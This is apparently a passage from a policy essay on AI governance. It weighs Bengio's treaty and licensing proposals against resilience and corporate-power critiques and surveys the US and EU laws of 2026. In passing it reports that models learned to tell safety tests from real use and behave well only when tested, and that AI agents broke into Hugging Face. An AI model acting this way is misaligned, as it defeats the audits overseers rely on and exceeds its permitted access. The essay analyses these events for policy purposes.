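He also called for a worldwide treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with trade barriers to pressure countries that don't comply. About a week after the hearing, Bengio (2023) told a federal advisory committee in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* that the first step should be talks with China. Poorer countries would join later in return for a share of AI's benefits. Compliance would be hard to check because software is easy to hide. In the blog post, he suggested advanced chips that run only approved code, but admitted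 that this safeguard would fail if training became far cheaper.

Bengio wanted public funding for open research into safe methods and better ways to govern AI, and for classified research into defences against "rogue" AI. According to the HDSR abstract, these defences would include aligned systems that could protect people from dangerous ones. He proposed a network of non-profit laboratories across a coalition of democracies, working closely with their security services. Spreading the work over several countries would help it survive if democracy failed in one of them.

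The proposal for defensive AI is the least convincing part of the plan. Defensive AI has to be both powerful and aligned, so it depends on solving the same problem that makes defences necessary. A secret programme run by America and its allies could also look like a weapons programme to China, the country Bengio wants to talk to first. He wants the laboratories to be independent of governments and under multilateral oversight because he worries about an arms race, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe they were.

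The essay also calls for strong democratic control over powerful AI, whether companies or governments hold it. Licensing could leave a few firms with enormous power, so Bengio would require a substantial fraction of licence holders to serve public goals. In the blog post he adds that governments could put independent scientists and members of civil society on the boards of AI companies. He says less about how voters could oversee classified research.

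### The case for resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan, who criticised fairness audits for looking only at the algorithm, opposes much of what Bengio proposes. He and Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton, wrote *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, but their arguments also apply to the licences and bans Bengio wants.

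They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers and executive orders. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands won't work for long. Nuclear controls work to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To gain more than a few months, a government would have to control which models companies and researchers may release. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls and leave society unprepared.

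Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their own software, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA. Their best precedent is automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. The tools are free to everyone, including criminals, yet they became central to defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions have been painful and that the US government has been bad at paying for resilience.

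Bengio can reply that this is an argument about misuse. In a loss of control, the danger comes from the developer's own system, so rules for developers fall on the people responsible. He also asks for legislation and treaties, not emergency orders. His answer to the charge that he would restrict people before any harm occurs is that a society can't recover from a disaster that ends its control over events. Much of his list, including tighter monitoring of biotechnology, is about resilience anyway. He doubts that defenders will always have the advantage, because a pathogen can spread while they are still looking for a cure. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can already act on.

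The objection is strongest against Bengio's plans for restricting access. As training gets cheaper, a register based on computing power and chips that run only approved code both become less useful, and he concedes this about the chips. The objection has little effect on his call for audits, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among the measures that both camps support, along with transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers.

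### Forecasts and policy by December 2026

In his August 2023 statement to the advisory committee, Bengio estimated that misuse would directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years, and that loss of control might come in as little as five years, in 2028. The first forecast is hard to judge because he didn't say what would count as a threat.

His expectation of fast progress has held up well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), which summarises an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, lists gold-medal performance in mathematics and AI agents in the top 5% at cybersecurity competitions. This suggests that models no longer lack reasoning. Models had also learned to tell safety tests from real use, which makes audits less reliable because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio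 said that several of his concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gardels described this in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* as a model going rogue. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) usefully distinguishes deviation from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. The break-in supports Bengio's claim that developers cannot guarantee what their systems will do, but it is not in itself evidence of self-preservation, and it falls well short of a situation in which nobody can stop the system.

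American states have since passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
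| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws require some of the documentation and auditing Bengio wanted, but the duties in the table are much lighter than licences or bans. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small firm with a dangerous model would be exempt. After the Hugging Face break-in, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warned that state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. It also found limits in the European Union's reporting rules.

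Bengio had asked for rules that went beyond voluntary guidelines, but the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The companies later agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

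Democratic control has also been weak. In September a coalition had to ask the administration, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. The coalition argued that Congress needed to see the framework to write its own rules.

Abroad, governments turned their attention away from existential risk at their 2025 summit in Paris, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Scientists have kept talking to one another, and Bengio served with researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab on the steering committee for Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026*. Their work is useful groundwork, but Bengio wanted an agreement between governments.

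The proposals closest to Bengio's came from the heads of AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Bengio tried to prevent this by demanding that many licence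 holders serve public goals. As reported, neither proposal includes a similar requirement.

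## The case that corporate power and present harms come first

By late 2026 the heads of AI companies were proposing rules for their own industry. Several contributors to HDSR's 2024 special issue had already objected to companies having that much influence. They wanted governments to deal with the harm AI was already doing and the few firms that controlled the technology, and some thought talk of extinction made this harder.

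### Why governments were unprepared

David Leslie and Antonella Maia Perini (2024), in *Future Shock: Generative AI and the International AI Policy and Governance Crisis*, wrote that governments had no effective rules for generative AI when it arrived and public concern grew, even though companies, governments, academics and campaigners had spent years writing standards and policies for responsible AI. They gave two sets of causes for this gap.

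Governments didn't properly enforce the copyright and data protection laws they already had, regulators lacked expertise in AI, and the public had little say in technical standards for trustworthy AI. Companies also advertised ethical principles to avoid binding rules, a practice called ethics washing, and some governments helped them by deregulating.

The other was the way companies built and sold generative AI. Developers trained ever larger models on more data than anyone could inspect, which made the models harder to understand and gave them abilities that were hard to foresee. Companies then quickly released the models to the public, exposing far more people to the models' faults and to misuse. Only a few large corporations had the data, computing power and skilled staff to do this, so they largely set the direction and pace. Leslie and Perini expected that power to become more concentrated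 if governments did not intervene.

The two sets of causes need different remedies. A government could hire hundreds of engineers for its data protection office and enforce every copyright claim without changing who owns the data centres.

The shorter Policy Forum papers mostly deal with particular gaps. *Scaling Up Mischief* (2023), by Jacob Metcalf and Ranjit Singh, is about red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its faults. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming*, Singh explained that testers can never try everything that users will, so relying on red-teaming alone creates a false sense of safety. Red-teaming also had no agreed definition, so a company could do very little and still say it had complied. Singh also wanted outside audits, impact assessments and ways for people to seek redress. He wanted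 courts to act as a check on regulators who get too close to the companies, although judges often reject claims about harm that hasn't happened yet. A later report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, looks for ways to involve the public in evaluating harm, beyond tests of finished systems.

Other contributors wrote about people and harms that AI policy tends to leave out. In *Unpacking AI Governance From the Margins*, Khan (2024) wrote about governance from outside the centres of power. At the launch, she criticised "policy panics" over generative AI that ignore the needs of the Global South. In *From Left Behind to Left Out*, Fendji (2024) wrote about people without internet access. He expects generative AI to affect them disproportionately, according to Queen Mary University of London, and wants urgent action to close the gap.

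Nicola Solomon wanted companies to license creative work, pay for it, and disclose when and how they use it. She said creators' incomes were already falling, and mentioned a Society of Authors survey of translators and illustrators who had lost work or pay to AI.

Tamara Kneese asked researchers to count the carbon and other resources that an AI system uses over its whole life. Later forecasts support her concern. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, slightly more than Japan does, according to MIT. That is more than double the earlier level, though data centres do plenty of work besides AI. Goldman Sachs Research expects fossil fuels to meet about 60% of the increase in demand, adding about 220 million tons to global carbon emissions.

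None of these problems depends on AI becoming smarter than people. A government that thinks Bengio is wrong about loss of control would still have to deal with them.

### Who should control frontier AI

Leslie also made a longer argument about power in *‘Frontier AI,’ Power, and the Public Interest*, written with Ashurst and fifteen others. It examines the international meetings of autumn 2023, including the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima Process. Officials there described humanity as standing at a crossroads, then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and safety institutes with few powers.

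Leslie and his co-authors reply that if the choice really is historic, people should ask who is making it. They ask who decides which AI systems get built, who owns the means of building them, and who gains or suffers from the results. They consider these questions deeper than the ones about testing models before release, which took up much of the summit. A company could pass every safety test and still alone decide what to build.

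They propose treating AI as a global public utility, under democratic control and with communities helping to set its goals. Electricity regulators can cap the price and require the supplier to serve everyone, and similar rules would make sense for AI if hospitals and schools came to depend on two or three AI companies. But an electricity company supplies a known product, and Leslie and his co-authors are mainly worried about who decides what to invent next. A publicly funded laboratory would address that worry better than a price regulator, so Bengio's proposed network of non-profit laboratories is closer to their aim than the disagreement over extinction suggests. Leslie doesn't dismiss severe risks. At the launch, he said the potential use of generative AI as a weapon demanded immediate attention.

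Making the utility global is the hardest part of the proposal. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that a crisis might bring governments together, but its case studies indicate that this works best when institutions, technical experts and monitoring systems already exist. It also finds that no international body has yet made substantial progress on governing AI. Such a utility would need much more authority than any of these bodies has, so the missing capacity that Leslie and Perini described would have to come first.

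Others who worry about concentrated power want to spread the technology instead. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes how Anthropic changed a model's behavior without informing users, then reversed the change after researchers complained. He argues that the real problem was the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make. He prefers open science, in which many people can examine and build on the same work. Open science works well against secrecy but poorly against dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall a model after publishing it, whereas a public utility could withhold one.

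### Extinction as a story about power

In *AI Safety Is a Narrative Problem*, Coldicutt (2024) went further than Leslie and his co-authors and questioned why anyone was talking about extinction at all. She wrote an earlier version in June 2023, after a series of open letters about AI and a tour by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Journalists had begun asking experts for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction.

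She argues that the story of a machine that might end the world benefits the people telling it. The story makes a better headline than a copyright dispute, and it makes the machine's builders look extraordinary, so politicians invite them in and ask for their advice on regulation. Meanwhile, copyright abuses and misinformation start to seem trivial. In a passage reproduced in jmason.ie's *AI Safety Is a Narrative Problem* (2026), she concludes that "the hidden object is not a technology, but a bid for power". In the earlier version, quoted at length in *AI can’t escape its past*, she called the story a market-expansion strategy and wrote that "elite corporate capture is the real existential risk".

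Coldicutt had also attended a question-and-answer session with Geoffrey Hinton in Cambridge. Hinton spoke expertly about neural networks but admitted to knowing little about politics or regulation, and the audience laughed. She thought this gap was serious because reporters were treating computer scientists as authorities on society. University of Glasgow's *AI narratives* (2024) describes her remedy as a wider understanding of technology that includes social, cultural and media literacy.

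The claim about motive is the weaker part of her case. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that it was "demonstrably false" to call the warnings a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had worried about extinction for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Some people have also given up influence to speak out, which is hard to explain as a bid for power. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks, and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the next year, saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products", Fortune (2026) reports.

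Coldicutt's argument is less strange as an explanation of what companies say. In September 2026 a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic set off another argument about extinction, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people called the post a blunder or "fear marketing", but pointed out that influential people in AI had said similar things for years. Anthropic's chief executive had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. But a sincere belief can still be good for business, so Coldicutt didn't need to prove insincerity. It would have been enough to show that executives gain power from talk of extinction.

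An open letter signed by executives and co-founders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google better supports her argument. Tech Policy Press noted that the letter called for guardrails and institutions but didn't specify who should pay for the guardrails or control the institutions. The signatories may have been sincere in their warning, but the letter didn't commit their companies to anything.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

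Coldicutt's claim about distraction is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its effects on society today or emphasised its benefits, then measured how worried people were about different risks.

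People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Across the experiments, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. According to the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

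This is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which frightening headlines push other worries out of readers' minds. But Coldicutt was mainly writing about journalists and politicians. Readers can worry about two things at once more easily than newspapers can find space for both or ministers can find time for them. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, so they can't show the effect of months of coverage.

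Policy research gives her some support. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and the language of threat. This shows that such language can influence a government, which a survey of readers couldn't show. It doesn't show that present harms got less attention as a result, because ministers might have ignored biased algorithms even without warnings of AI catastrophe.

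The European Union is a counterexample, since it took up both extinction risk and everyday uses of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Three months later negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act, most of which concerns ordinary uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

Campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises when campaigners discuss jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. Less than a year later, a post by Jacob Coxon about the dangers of AI passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation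 post in 2024, according to Fortune. But views don't measure lasting engagement, so the finding may still hold.

### How concentrated AI is in 2026

Leslie and Perini's worry about a handful of corporations looks different now that good models are cheap and easy to get. Many of these are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the trained parameters. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted such models, according to a congressional report described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The Republican committee chairs behind the report consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

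AI has also become much cheaper to use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

A business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't need the developer's permission to keep using it. This weakens the case for treating AI as a utility, since utility regulation mostly protects customers who can't switch to another supplier. But prices are falling for abilities that already exist. Building the next generation of models still takes enormous resources, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the race for scale favours the companies that already own those resources.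 In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI first and second.

Open-weight developers depend on concentrated resources too. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Delays at laboratories that publish their models would also hold back everyone who relies on free copies.

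Cheap models also do little to reduce the AI industry's political influence. Brookings reports that the people financing and directing AI have increased their political spending as local opposition to data centres has grown. So Leslie and Perini's description still fits the development of new models and the politics around it, but no longer fits access to models that are a few months old.

### Whether effective regulation is still missing

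The EU AI Act is the obvious objection to Leslie and Perini's claim that effective regulation was absent. It came into force in August 2024, three months after they published, and goes much further than a voluntary code. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. It also has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. Fines for banned practices can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

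Legislators delayed the high-risk requirements, which would do the most to address the present harms these essays describe. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the requirements for general-purpose models in August 2025. The main high-risk requirements were due in August 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028.

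Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser discussed the plan to revise the Act in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). They report that observers saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the plan, and that groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now feared losing protections they had fought for. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser object to the certainty on both sides. They argue that nobody yet knows AI's long-term effects, so legislators should expect to get some things wrong and keep revising the rules. They point out that the authorities who first oversaw steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded.

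This is good advice in general, but it is a weak argument for the delay. Regulators learn from rules by applying them, and nobody had yet applied the high-risk requirements, so postponing them also postpones the evidence that Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to use.

The parts of the Act already in force also have gaps. LawAI examined the Act's reporting duties after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and concluded that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret those duties in light of their purpose. It also cited the RubyGems incident of May 2026 and the breach of an Australian government health portal in June as examples of the danger of underreporting.

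The number of state AI laws in the United States rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They asked whether state AI rules let a person find out that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and get it corrected. They read 49 documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council, some before and some after the state published its AI plan in July 2026.

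North Carolina requires its agencies to track the AI systems they use. It also directs them to notify people the systems may affect, but the document containing that instruction says it creates no enforceable right. The state's provisions for challenging and correcting AI decisions are still only advisory. Someone in the position of Glenn Rodríguez, who found the mistake on his COMPAS form too late, might therefore learn that a state agency had used AI but have no AI-specific right to make the agency fix the error.

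Gaikwad and colleagues call this "visibility-first" governance, because officials can see the systems before the public can do anything about them. They also cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of them. Both findings fit Leslie and Perini's account of missing capacity better than a simple lack of law. North Carolina's plan does name someone responsible for each missing protection and sets deadlines in 2026 and 2027, so people will soon be able to check whether the state has kept its promises.
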